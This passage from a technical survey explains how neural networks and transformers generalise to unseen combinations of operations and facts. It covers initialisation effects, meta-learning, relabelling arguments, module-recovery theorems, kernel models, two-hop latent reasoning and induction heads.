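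Mészáros and colleagues then asked what an ideal learner *should* do with a broken prompt. They adapted Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each additional bit of program halves an explanation's initial weight. The learner keeps the explanations that fit the training data and combines their predictions of how the prompt continues, according to their weights.

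In the digit tasks, for example, suppose J has appeared only in first and third position. The simplest explanation is that J always uses the same table. Any explanation that gives J a different table in second position must also specify that table. This takes about 33 bits for an arbitrary table, so each such explanation gets roughly a ten-billionth of the simplest one's weight. These alternatives also spread their weight over different answers, while the simplest explanation puts all its weight on one. The ideal learner therefore expects J to keep its table.

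In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the initial weights hardly matter in the long run, because the data eventually correct them. But here, explanations that differ only on impossible prompts fit any amount of training data equally well, so the learner's initial preference between them never changes. Program length also depends on the programming language, so someone has to choose what counts as simple. No computer can carry out the method, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program.

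Real transformers show some preference of this kind. A transformer trained on aⁿbⁿ first learned to put a's before b's and only later to match their numbers. Mészáros and colleagues regard the order rule as simpler, and take the fact that it was learned first as a sign of a bias towards simplicity. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns how a model learns the training data, and a model could learn the simpler rule first without extending it to broken prompts.

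### How initial weights affect the outcome

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can also behave differently because they start from different random weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, tested this with four numbered operations: 1 adds 5, 2 adds 1, 3 subtracts 2 and 4 subtracts 8. Each task applies two operations in order, which gives 16 possible pairs. Fourteen pairs appeared in training with correct answers. The pair (3, 4) should subtract 10, but its training answers subtracted 6 instead. The pair (4, 3) never appeared in training.

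A model can fit all the training data and still answer (4, 3) in either of two ways. If it has learned the four operations and treats (3, 4) as an exception, it will answer x − 10. But additions and subtractions give the same result in either order, so every other pair of different operations has the same answer both ways round in training. A model that has learned that order does not matter will copy the answer for (3, 4), which is x − 6.

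The scale of the initial weights determined which answer the transformers gave. With small initial weights, they composed the operations and answered x − 10. With larger ones, they answered x − 6, in some settings almost every time. With very large initial weights, deep models could not reliably handle new numbers even for the pairs they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with nine learning rates and reported the best score for each of the two answers, averaged over three seeds. The results therefore show what is possible at a given scale, and a single training run may give a less clear result.

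They explain the pattern by how much a network has to learn. A network with small weights has to build up its capacity gradually, and learning four operations fits the data with the least capacity. A network with larger weights has enough capacity to learn ten separate mappings, one for each unordered pair. With very large weights, it can memorise every example individually. Attention patterns in two-layer models are consistent with this account. In the models that composed, attention first combined the number with each operation's token, and a later layer combined the results. In the models that copied, attention merged the two operation tokens first, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) became almost indistinguishable before they were combined with the number.

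The same trend appeared in GPT-2, a larger transformer design, and in two benchmarks. One was a version of SCAN in which "turn left" occurs only on its own in training. The other was COGS, in which models translate English sentences into logical forms. With 20,000 training examples, both settings scored over 99% on COGS sentences of the trained kinds but differed clearly on new kinds. However, in these tests the models with small initial weights also had stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, so the tests cannot show how much each contributed.

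The training data contain an exception, and whether it should extend to the reversed pair is a matter of judgement, so the models that answered x − 10 did not necessarily understand the task better than the others. The experiment shows that a setting most users never see can change the answer to an untrained task without affecting accuracy on trained ones. Theory does little to explain this so far. In another paper called *Position*, about self-supervised learning, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) note that identifiability theory does not account for initialisation and has almost no results for finite amounts of data.

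### Training a bias

Developers can also try to teach a bias through the training procedure. Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, start from the same premise, that a data set is usually compatible with many ways of generalising. Their method draws a batch of training sentences and a second batch of similar ones. For instance, "The girl changed a sandwich beside the table" might be paired with "The block was changed by the girl". The model makes a trial update on the first batch. The method then adjusts the weights to lower both the loss on the first batch and the loss on the second batch after the trial update. Memorising a whole phrase from the first batch helps little if the second uses the same words in another arrangement. The method improved accuracy over ordinary training on both SCAN and COGS.

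Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small tasks, or episodes. Each episode had its own randomly generated grammar for translating made-up words into coloured circles. In one grammar, "dax" means red, "lug" means blue and "kiki" reverses the order of the items on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one. The prompt contained a few solved examples, and the network had to translate new phrases from the same grammar. Because the meanings changed from episode to episode, memorising them didn't help, and the network had to learn how to work out the meanings of words from examples and then combine them.

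The network was tested with its weights fixed, on a grammar that had not occurred in training. Given 14 examples, it translated correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for 25 human participants. The network from the best of ten training runs made no errors when it always chose its most likely answer. The resemblance to people is partly by design, because the training answers included typical human mistakes at roughly the human rate.

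Training on episodes in which the meanings of words kept changing greatly reduced errors on existing benchmarks. In one SCAN test, "jump" occurs in training only on its own, and the model must then use it in longer commands. The same kind of transformer had an error rate of 99.27% after ordinary training and 0.22% after training on these episodes. On new uses of words in COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect in a network trained on many related tasks, which could combine rules about colours and animals in ways missing from its examples.

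This kind of training could also help with blick. After training on thousands of episodes, each with a new word for a new table, a model may treat blick as another table and read its entries from the solved cases. But the training data still leave open how the model will behave on kinds of episode they do not include. Lake and Baroni's network inferred some rules that had played no part in its training, but it had an error rate of 100% on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. They conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the phrases are new, but that it does not by itself extend to new kinds of episode.

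### People go beyond their data too

Any finite set of observations fits countless rules, and people have to choose among them just as neural networks do. People can plainly generalise, so this problem alone does not show that language models cannot.

Lake and Baroni measured the assumptions people bring to such tasks. They asked 29 participants to guess the meanings of seven phrases made up of unknown words, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", without showing them any examples. No answer could be wrong, yet 17 participants gave each word one coloured circle, kept the circles in the order of the words and never gave two phrases the same meaning. In total, 27 of the 29 gave every phrase a different meaning.

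Such assumptions can also cause errors. In the task with 14 examples, about a quarter of people's errors came from translating each word into exactly one circle, even where the examples showed that a word did something else. People also don't always extrapolate better than networks. In a small pilot study by Mészáros and colleagues, participants saw three strings of aⁿbⁿ and then completed broken prompts. They matched the numbers of a's and b's less often than the transformer did, though the study was too small to support a general comparison. Conklin and colleagues suggest that human biases may come partly from limited memory, which may push people towards reusable parts. This pressure is weaker for a large network because it can memorise more.

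The comparison with people shows that the argument does not prove that networks cannot generalise compositionally. Reizinger and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and their own transformers often followed a rule that the loss did not require. But people have an advantage over networks because they share many biases with each other. Someone who assumes that J works the same way in the middle will usually find that whoever set the exercise assumed it too. A network's bias comes from its architecture, initial weights and training, and it may not match what its users expect. The transformers that answered x − 6 had fitted their training data just as well as those that answered x − 10.

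The formal argument is therefore compatible with any score from 0% to 100% for J in the middle. The data alone do not guarantee success, but the argument gives no reason to predict failure, and only tests of actual models can show whether their biases favour the right answer. Blick is harder if its table is arbitrary, because without solved cases any learner, human or machine, will get one digit in ten right on average, whatever its inductive biases.

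## When the seen combinations determine the unseen ones

Suppose a model answers every two-step task by applying one function for the first operation and another for the second, and each operation keeps the same function across tasks. Even then, its training may not determine the answer to a new combination. If training shows only final answers, a model can be trained on every operation and still lack the information needed to combine them.

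### A hidden digit can be relabelled

Let A and B be first steps, and C and D second steps. As before, A adds 3, B multiplies by 3 and C subtracts from 9, keeping only the last digit. D is one of the arbitrary tables:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of D | 5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

All four operations are invertible, meaning that no two inputs share an output. Training consists of (A, C) and (B, D) with all ten starting digits, and the test task is (A, D). The test task lies inside the span because training includes A in first position and D in second.

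If we replace A with an operation that adds 4, and C with one that subtracts its input from 10, again keeping the last digit, the digit that passes from A to C is one higher than before. The new C cancels this increase exactly, so the final digit stays the same. The table follows the starting digit 6 through all four tasks.

| Task | In training? | Original operations | A and C replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
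| (A, C) | yes | 6, 9, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| (B, D) | yes | 6, 8, 7 | 6, 8, 7 |
| (A, D) | no | 6, 9, 3 | 6, 0, 5 |
| (B, C) | no | 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 2 |

Both models answer every training question correctly but disagree on the two new tasks. In this example, one model was built from the other using the relabelling "add 1", but any one-to-one relabelling h of the ten digits would work. Let CA mean "A, then C", and let h⁻¹ be the operation that undoes h. Replacing A by hA and C by Ch⁻¹ leaves the training answers unchanged, because Ch⁻¹hA = CA and DB contains neither A nor C, but it changes DA to DhA. There are 10! relabellings, about 3.6 million, and each gives a different table for (A, D), so the training data do not rule out any one-to-one table for that task.

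This freedom disappears if the data include the steps, because the learner would then see A turn 6 into 9. The theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues assumes visible steps, so their learner only needs to see each operation in each position.

### A task that links the others

Adding (B, C) to the training data fixes the answer to (A, D). The altered model now makes a visible mistake, since it turns 6 into 2 instead of 1. A model can still relabel the hidden digit, but only if all four operations use the same relabelling, and then h and h⁻¹ cancel in (A, D) as well. The answer follows from the three training tasks:

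DA = (DB)(CB)⁻¹(CA)

The right-hand side works from right to left. Starting from 6, (A, C) gives 0. In the training answers for (B, C), the starting digit that also gives 0 is 3. Because C is invertible, it must have received the same hidden digit in both cases, so A turns 6 into the same digit that B turns 3 into. Applying D to that digit gives the same result either way. Training shows that (B, D) turns 3 into 3, so (A, D) turns 6 into 3, which is correct. The learner can work this out without knowing that the hidden digit was 9.

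The argument fails if C loses information. If C output only whether its input was odd or even, the starting digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would all give the same result under (B, C), but D would give five different answers for them. The argument also fails if the hidden step can hold more than a digit, so it may not apply to a model with spare capacity even when it applies to a smaller one. Suppose A outputs red digits and B outputs blue ones, C ignores the colour, and D has separate tables for red and blue digits. The model can then get all three training tasks right whatever is in the red table, which determines the answer to (A, D).

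Training tasks determine the unseen ones only if shared operations link them all. With ten invertible operations in each of two positions, there are 100 tasks. Nineteen tasks can link all 20 operation–position pairs if each task after the first shares one operation with an earlier task and adds a new one, and those 19 determine the other 81. But if five of the first steps occur only with five of the second steps, and the other five only with the rest, training can include 50 tasks and leave the other 50 undetermined. Random samples that include every operation are usually linked, but data with a pattern may not be, such as a textbook whose algebra and geometry exercises never share a step.

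A real network can fail on unseen combinations even when the training tasks are linked. Ramesh and colleagues trained direct-answer transformers on 500 pairs of one-to-one tables. These pairs almost certainly linked all the tables, yet the models failed on new pairs. The equation holds for models that apply one stored function after another, and these transformers evidently fit the data in some other way.

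### Recovering modules from linked tasks

*Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for parts that are added together instead of applied in sequence. Each part, or module, is a matrix of weights. For each task, the first layer of a small "teacher" network is the sum of a few modules, each multiplied by a number. A "student" network of the same design is given the teacher's inputs and outputs for each task, but not which modules produced them.

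A student trained on tasks that combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6 has been trained on all six modules, but it can still fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. No training task combines a module from 1 to 3 with one from 4 to 6, so the student may store its hidden neurons in one order for the first group and another for the second. The neurons then don't match when it adds module 1 to module 6. This is the relabelling problem again, with h as a reordering of neurons. Adding training tasks that combine 3 and 4 forces both groups to use the same order.

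The theorem has two conditions on the training tasks. *Compositional support* requires every module to occur in training, and *connected support* requires a chain of shared modules between any two training combinations. The student must also have as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher, and fit it perfectly over the whole range of inputs. If these conditions hold, the student will solve every combination, and its modules will be linear mixtures of the teacher's. When tasks combine two modules, three tasks with different multipliers are enough for each training pair, which makes 15 tasks in the six-module example. Schug and colleagues also give counterexamples showing that, in this setting, generalisation can fail when modules are missing, the tasks are not linked or the student has a different number of hidden neurons.

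Their experiments largely agree. The student's modules matched the teacher's closely when the tasks were linked, and less well when they were not. With multipliers of only 0 or 1, the match also worsened noticeably once the student had more than eight times the teacher's hidden neurons or twice its modules. In a grid world where an agent collected coloured objects, splitting the agent's possible preferences into unconnected clusters raised the error on new combinations, even though training covered a similar number of combinations. The students still overfitted to the number of modules in a training task, and did worse when a test task combined more modules.

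### Assuming more about how parts combine

Other guarantees restrict the way the parts come together. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023), each component of an input has its own function, and a composing function C merges the results:

f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

In their example, z₁ and z₂ describe two small shapes, φ₁ and φ₂ draw them, and C lays one drawing over the other. Neither drawing depends on the other, so this structure also differs from applying one digit operation to the output of another.

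The model has to use the same C as the process that generated the data, and fit the training images perfectly. Those images must include every value of each component, but need not include every combination. They must also vary enough to reveal what each component function does. If one shape always covers part of the other, no model can learn what the hidden part looks like, so every pixel of the rear shape has to be visible in some image. The proof also assumes that the functions are smooth and that the model's drawings are correct at one starting point. Without the second assumption, the model could shift one component's output and cancel the change with an opposite shift in the other's.

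Wiedemer and colleagues tested this by training networks on images in which one shape stayed in a standard form while the other varied. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A single large network scored 0.948 on combinations of the trained kind but −0.500 over all combinations. A network with the composing step built in scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same two tests. When training left a gap in the positions of a shape, this second network's errors were concentrated in that gap. When the two shapes were always so close together in training that one permanently hid part of the other, its score over all combinations fell to 0.589.

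The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With a different way of handling transparency, no training set can meet the requirement about revealing each component, yet the network scored 0.979 over all combinations. A more serious limitation for language is that C must be known in advance. We can reasonably specify how one picture covers another, but nobody can write down the corresponding function for language.

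*On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) avoids the need for a known C by limiting what the model can compute. It considers models that process sequences, and assumes that the model can represent the true rule, has unlimited training data and minimises its expected error exactly. In one example, a model learns to multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. The training pairs all lie inside a diamond around (0.5, 0.5), so either number can be 0.9, but not both at once. The model must then multiply unseen pairs such as (0.9, 0.9).

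Ahuja and Mansouri's simplest transformer has one attention layer without softmax normalisation, followed by a single layer whose activation function is invertible. If training includes every pair of values at every two positions in the sequence, this model gets all longer combinations right, including sequences longer than any it trained on. For a simpler architecture that adds up a separate contribution from each token, training only has to include every individual value. The sequences must also fill solid regions of the input space. Words cannot meet this condition because they are discrete, but Ahuja and Mansouri extend several results to discrete tokens. In tests with ten-token sequences, four architectures had average squared errors below 0.00001 on new combinations. In each case, the true rule came from the same architecture as the model.

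The proof fails without the limits on capacity, because a flexible enough model can match the true rule in training and differ from it everywhere else. Ahuja and Mansouri leave open whether gradient descent would reach such a solution. Their framework also excludes written intermediate steps.

### What happens as ordinary networks grow

Redhardt and colleagues, including two members of Schug's team, then tested whether ordinary networks need such restrictions. They trained multilayer perceptrons, stacks of fully connected layers with no built-in modules. Each task combined up to K of M modules, so the number of tasks grew roughly as Mᴷ. In the main family of tasks, each task weighted its chosen modules by strengths between 0.5 and 1 and summed them to form the hidden layer of a teacher network. The perceptron received an input and a description of the task, and had to reproduce the teacher's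 output. In a second family, it had to learn the best behaviour in a grid world whose rewards combined simpler ones.

They held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks for testing. Accuracy on the held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew, whether the increase came from adding modules, combining more modules in each task or holding out fewer tasks. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks in the family. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than perceptrons.

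Larger networks also generalised better when they had enough data, although the capacity limits in the earlier theorems might suggest the opposite, since a larger network has more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for simple solutions, and prove that a simple solution exists. A perceptron can approximate any teacher in the main family to within an error ε using a number of neurons that grows in proportion to 1/√ε + M, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many neurons. The theorem does not establish that training finds the smaller solution, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

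Scale did not make up for poor coverage. With 16 modules combined up to three at a time, generalisation was worse when training omitted a module or split the modules into unconnected groups. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that, for unconnected groups, different teachers can produce identical training data, so no student of any design is guaranteed to generalise. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few very rare ones noticeably lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that a network can memorise the few tasks in which a rare module occurs. In this experiment, a module could therefore meet both support conditions and still be too rare to learn properly.

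The form of the task description mattered less. The perceptrons generalised whether they received the list of module strengths, a sentence naming the modules or a set of solved examples. The table gives R² for 16 modules combined up to three at a time. The last two columns show how well a linear decoder recovered the modules and their strengths from the description and from the network's third layer.

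| Task description | New combinations | Decoded from description | Decoded from network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module strengths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Strengths after a fixed rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Strengths scrambled by a neural network | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Strengths reshuffled by intervals | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Solved examples | 0.97 | −0.23 | 0.90 |

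When solved examples described the task, a linear decoder could not recover the modules from the description but could recover them from the network, which must therefore have inferred them. Across data sets and model sizes, decoding worked better on networks that generalised better. Even when the input stated the module strengths, networks that generalised poorly had lost this information in their deeper layers. These results are partly expected, because Redhardt and colleagues prove that some decoder can recover the modules if a model solves nearly all tasks and the tasks are distinguishable. The proof does not show that a linear decoder is enough, so that is an empirical finding.

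They found a weaker version of the pattern in four image generators, using prompts such as a panda that has melon for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on prompt types whose parts were easier to decode, and decodability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success. This correlation doesn't show that decodability causes success, because an unusual prompt could be both harder to represent and harder to draw.

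The claim in the paper's title, that scaling "can" lead to compositional generalisation, is accurate for tasks whose structure the researchers control. Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, report that more diverse data improved compositional generalisation in vision models, but more data alone did not. In their tests, the pretrained models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

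### Models that only add up what they have seen

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies *kernel models*, whose internal representation stays fixed while training adjusts only the final weights that produce the answer. These models approximate networks that are very wide or start with large weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share.

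They prove that such a model's output is a sum of values, one for each component of the input and one for each combination of those components that occurred together in training. For two components, the output on a training input is

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

For a new pair, the last term is absent and only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) remains. The model can therefore fit any training data, but can generalise to new pairs only if the correct answers are sums of this kind. It cannot learn, for example, that if x belongs with y and y with z, then x belongs with z.

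The same limit applies to the digit tasks. Training on (A, C), (B, C) and (B, D) shows A and D each with the starting digit 6, but never together. A kernel model's output for (A, D) on 6 therefore has no term that depends on both operations. The correct answer requires applying D to A's output, which a sum without such a term cannot reproduce in general. The training data determine the answer for a model that applies functions in sequence, but a kernel model cannot use them to find it. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that transformers composed arithmetic operations when their initial weights were small, although their experiment did not test this explanation.

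Even when sums suffice, the model may learn the wrong values. Suppose it learns to add two numbers from −4 to 4, training only on pairs that include a zero, and its representation gives a weight of 0.4 to each number and 0.2 to the pair as a whole. Gradient descent finds the smallest final weights that fit the training data, and these split each answer between the nonzero number and the pair in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2. For 3 + 0 = 3, the model assigns 2 to the number 3 and 1 to the pair (3, 0). It treats 0 + 3 in the same way. It has no learned value for the unseen pair (3, 3), so it answers 3 + 3 with 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 6.

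Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorisation leak*, because part of what the model should have learned about the numbers has gone into remembering the pairs. In their family of addition tasks, every new answer shrinks by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the weight on each number and p is how many numbers training pairs with all the others. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3. If training includes every pair containing −1, 0 or 1, then p = 3 and m rises to 6/7, so the answer to 3 + 3 improves to about 5.1. The leak disappears only when the representation gives no weight to the pair.

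A *shortcut bias* is a preference for a simpler pattern that works on much of the training data. In the paper's example, an input has two features, each of which indicates category 1 or 2, and a context that determines which feature to follow. Training omits every case in which the first feature indicates 2 and the second indicates 1. A model that always answers 1 when the context selects the first feature, and 2 when it selects the second, is right on two thirds of the training cases. A model can adopt this shortcut and memorise the exceptions. It will be wrong on every omitted case, because the correct answers there are 2 and 1 respectively. Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the omitted cases, depending on the representation.

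Both problems appeared in ordinary image networks, which also adjust their internal representations during training. When these networks added numbers shown as pictures, their answers to new sums were too small in roughly the proportional way the theory predicts, and more varied training reduced the error. On the context task, they did worse than chance when training omitted the whole group of cases, and better than chance when it omitted fewer. Lippl and Stachenfeld leave large language models to future work, but their results show that a network can start with cleanly separated components and still combine them wrongly.

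### Which conditions could be checked for a language model

Current language models do not meet the conditions on the model in the guarantees of Wiedemer and colleagues, Ahuja and Mansouri, and Schug and colleagues, because they have many layers, use softmax attention and never fit their data perfectly. This is not evidence that language models will fail, because each set of conditions is only sufficient for success. Even the two support conditions are necessary only for a guarantee in the module families.

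Coverage and linking depend only on the training tasks. Researchers who build a fine-tuning set can list its operations, record which ones occur together and see whether any group never occurs with the others. They can also check whether an operation loses information. For text from the internet, they would first have to decide what counts as an operation. One example that combines two operations in an open training corpus would establish that they are linked, but failing to find one would prove little, because the same operation can be worded in many ways.

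Decoding a task's components from a model's activations can show whether the model represents the components, but not whether training determined how to combine them. This method requires access to the activations, which is available for open-weight models.

A researcher can also use the equation for DA to test a model without its training data or activations. The test is to ask the model for its direct answers to (A, C), (B, C), (B, D) and (A, D) on all ten digits and check whether they satisfy the equation. If the answers to the first three tasks are one-to-one and the equation fails, the model is not applying four fixed digit operations in sequence. If the equation holds, the model may be composing the operations, or it may have memorised all four tasks.

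## How transformers combine facts and functions without writing steps

To answer (A, D) directly, a model has to get from the starting digit to the final one in a single pass through its layers. The middle digit exists only as numbers inside the network. Researchers mostly study this kind of composition with facts. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a *two-hop* question because it takes two lookups, first for the performer (John Lennon) and then for his spouse (Yoko Ono). Lennon is the *bridge entity*, the output of the first lookup and the input to the second.

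Ramesh and colleagues' point about functions stored in the wrong order also applies to facts. Suppose a network is asked for the wife of the singer of *Imagine*. If early layers identify John Lennon, later layers can use that result to retrieve Yoko Ono. But if the network stores the fact about *Imagine* in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's marriage in layer 10, it identifies Lennon too late to look up his wife, unless it writes his name before answering.

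Layer order alone should not make every answer wrong. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. Accuracy would then be around 50%, or higher if the model stored some facts in several places.

Questions about famous people are poor tests of whether a model can combine facts, because the training text may already contain the combined fact. If it contains the statement that Yoko Ono married the singer of *Imagine*, a model could name her without first identifying the singer as John Lennon. The most informative experiments therefore use invented facts.

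### Training far past memorisation

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, making 40,000 single facts. The training data included all of these and many two-hop facts derived from 95% of them. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

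The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it got at most 9.2% of new two-hop combinations right, even when both facts came from the 95%. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. This long-delayed generalisation is called *grokking*. On two-hop questions about the other 5%, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used two techniques. The *logit lens* converts an internal state into a score for each word in the vocabulary, which shows which word the state most resembles. *Causal tracing* replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from a different question and checks whether the answer changes. By layer 5, the grokked model represented both the bridge entity and the second relation. Layers 5 to 8 used them to look up the answer. The bridge entity was already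 present before grokking, but it had little effect on the answer. Apparently, the model had memorised most two-hop facts as single facts and only gradually built the second lookup.

Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution has to store. In one run, training had 7.2 two-hop facts for each of the 38,000 single facts in the main group, or about 274,000. Memorising all the single and two-hop facts takes about 312,000 entries. Using two lookups takes at most 76,000, because each single fact is stored at most once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay and a higher ratio of two-hop to single facts both made generalisation faster, while more data at the same ratio did not. With a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished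 fitting the training data. However, only about 19 two-hop facts per single fact were possible, so that training set contained roughly 95% of them.

The same account explains the failure on the other 5%. Training favours storing a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if some training example uses that fact as a second hop. On the failed questions, layer 5 still held the right bridge entity and the right relation, but the upper layers had no copy of the fact to look up. These questions lie outside the span, like digit tasks with J in second position when the training data had J only in other positions.

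The result was different for comparison questions, such as which of two people is older, given each person's age as a separate fact. The model again needed prolonged training, but it then succeeded even with facts that training had never used in a comparison. The two lookups are independent, so the lower layers can do both at once from a single copy of each fact, and the upper layers only compare the results.

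Reusing the same weights in several layers may help with composition, because one stored copy can then serve both hops. A variant of this kind improved Wang and colleagues' results on the 5%. However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a later study of transformers with shared weights, reports that a model can grok without forming the two-lookup circuit and can form the circuit without grokking. Delayed success on new questions is therefore not enough to show that a model finds the bridge entity.

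### Invented facts in pretrained models

Balesni and colleagues looked for the same limitation in pretrained language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 pairs of invented facts. In one pair, for example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, training also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written steps. For the other 243, training included only the single facts.

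All four models learned the single facts. They did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. The paper was first titled *The Two-Hop Curse* for this reason. Wang and colleagues' account predicts the failure, because training never used the facts in the 243 test pairs as second hops.

But when Balesni and colleagues trained Llama's lower layers on the first facts and its middle layers on the second facts, so that the lookups could run in order, the accuracy of direct answers stayed close to chance. They also trained an internal state to resemble the bridge entity, which worked for the questions used in training but not for new ones.

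They suggest that the two lookups may represent the bridge entity differently. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, whereas learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Training on the two facts separately does not require these internal representations to match. When the model writes "Hay", that output becomes an input for the second lookup.

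Direct answers improved when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The improvement from shared documents may not involve two lookups, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach a direct link between them. A stronger test combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, Llama learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. No earlier text could have linked the fictional person to the answer, so success required composition.

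Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama answered about 20% of these questions correctly. It knew over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so it combined the two in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. Balesni and colleagues leave open why one real fact makes such a difference. Perhaps ordinary text often uses facts about Scala as second hops, giving the upper layers a usable copy, but their experiment does not test this.

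### A shared representation between layers

Copying from the prompt shows more clearly how one layer's output must match what a later layer looks for. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", a good guess for the next token is C. A transformer can make this guess with two attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The first marks each token with the one before it, so C receives the mark "after B". The second, an *induction head*, starts from the latest B, searches for a matching mark and finds C.

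In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small transformers on this task. The training data used repeated segments of 10 to 19 tokens, with some tokens much more common than others. The test data used segments of 25 tokens, with every token equally common. After about 2,000 training steps, a two-layer model suddenly began to solve both the training and test versions. At the same time, the directions the first head wrote to aligned with the directions the second head read from. One-layer models learned only which tokens were common.

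The match has a simple mathematical form. Let y be the vector for an earlier token and x the vector for the current one. The first head writes y through a matrix W_OV, and the second compares the result with x through a matrix W_QK. The match score is

xᵀ W_QK W_OV y

When the product W_QK W_OV is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is close to a multiple of xᵀy, which is largest when x and y are alike. This works for any token, however rare it was in training. But with fewer than about 740 different repeated segments in training, the model failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise the segments if there were few enough.

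Song and colleagues found the same kind of matching in pretrained models. They propose that many attention heads communicate through one shared *bridge subspace*, a small set of directions in the model's internal vectors. When they restricted a quarter of GPT-2's attention heads to 50 such directions for comparing tokens, copying accuracy fell only slightly. Removing those directions reduced it sharply. Swapping W_QK matrices between induction heads also had little effect, but substituting matrices from randomly chosen other heads did much more damage.

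Song and colleagues then switched off 50 induction heads in larger models. Accuracy fell sharply on tasks where arbitrary symbols replaced the usual names or category labels, but hardly changed on the ordinary versions of the same tasks. They suggest that memorised knowledge is enough for the familiar wording. With written steps, Llama 2 70B solved 59% of a set of school mathematics problems. Removing 250 induction heads reduced this to 1%, while removing 250 random heads reduced it to 50%.

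These results support the idea that composition needs a shared internal representation. They do not establish why the models failed on Russ and Hay, because copying moves information already in the prompt, while a two-hop question about stored facts also requires the model to retrieve those facts from its weights.

### Learning two steps from final answers

A network that sees only final answers has to discover the bridge entity for itself. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, asked how much data this takes. In their two-hop task, a random table f₁ turns two symbols into a hidden symbol b, and a second random table f₂ combines b with a third symbol:

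t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The training data contain x₁, x₂, x₃ and t, but never b. A learner can still learn that two different pairs of symbols behave alike. Suppose the training data give the Seine as the river for both "the capital of France" and "the city with the Louvre". If they also give the mayor of the capital of France, the learner can name the same mayor for the city with the Louvre, without having seen that question or the name "Paris".

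Chang and colleagues call the two phrases *functionally equivalent*. Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they appear in the data with at least k of the same contexts and give the same result in every context they share. The *k-coverage* of a training set contains all its inputs, plus any input that a learner can reach from them through one or more swaps of equivalent fragments. A higher k means stronger evidence, since one shared context can mislead. Rouen is also on the Seine, so "the city with Rouen Cathedral" would give the same river as the two phrases but a different mayor.

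Coverage depends only on the data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Coverage Principle*, an earlier version of the paper, that if a learner generalises only by such substitutions, its answers outside coverage are unidentifiable.

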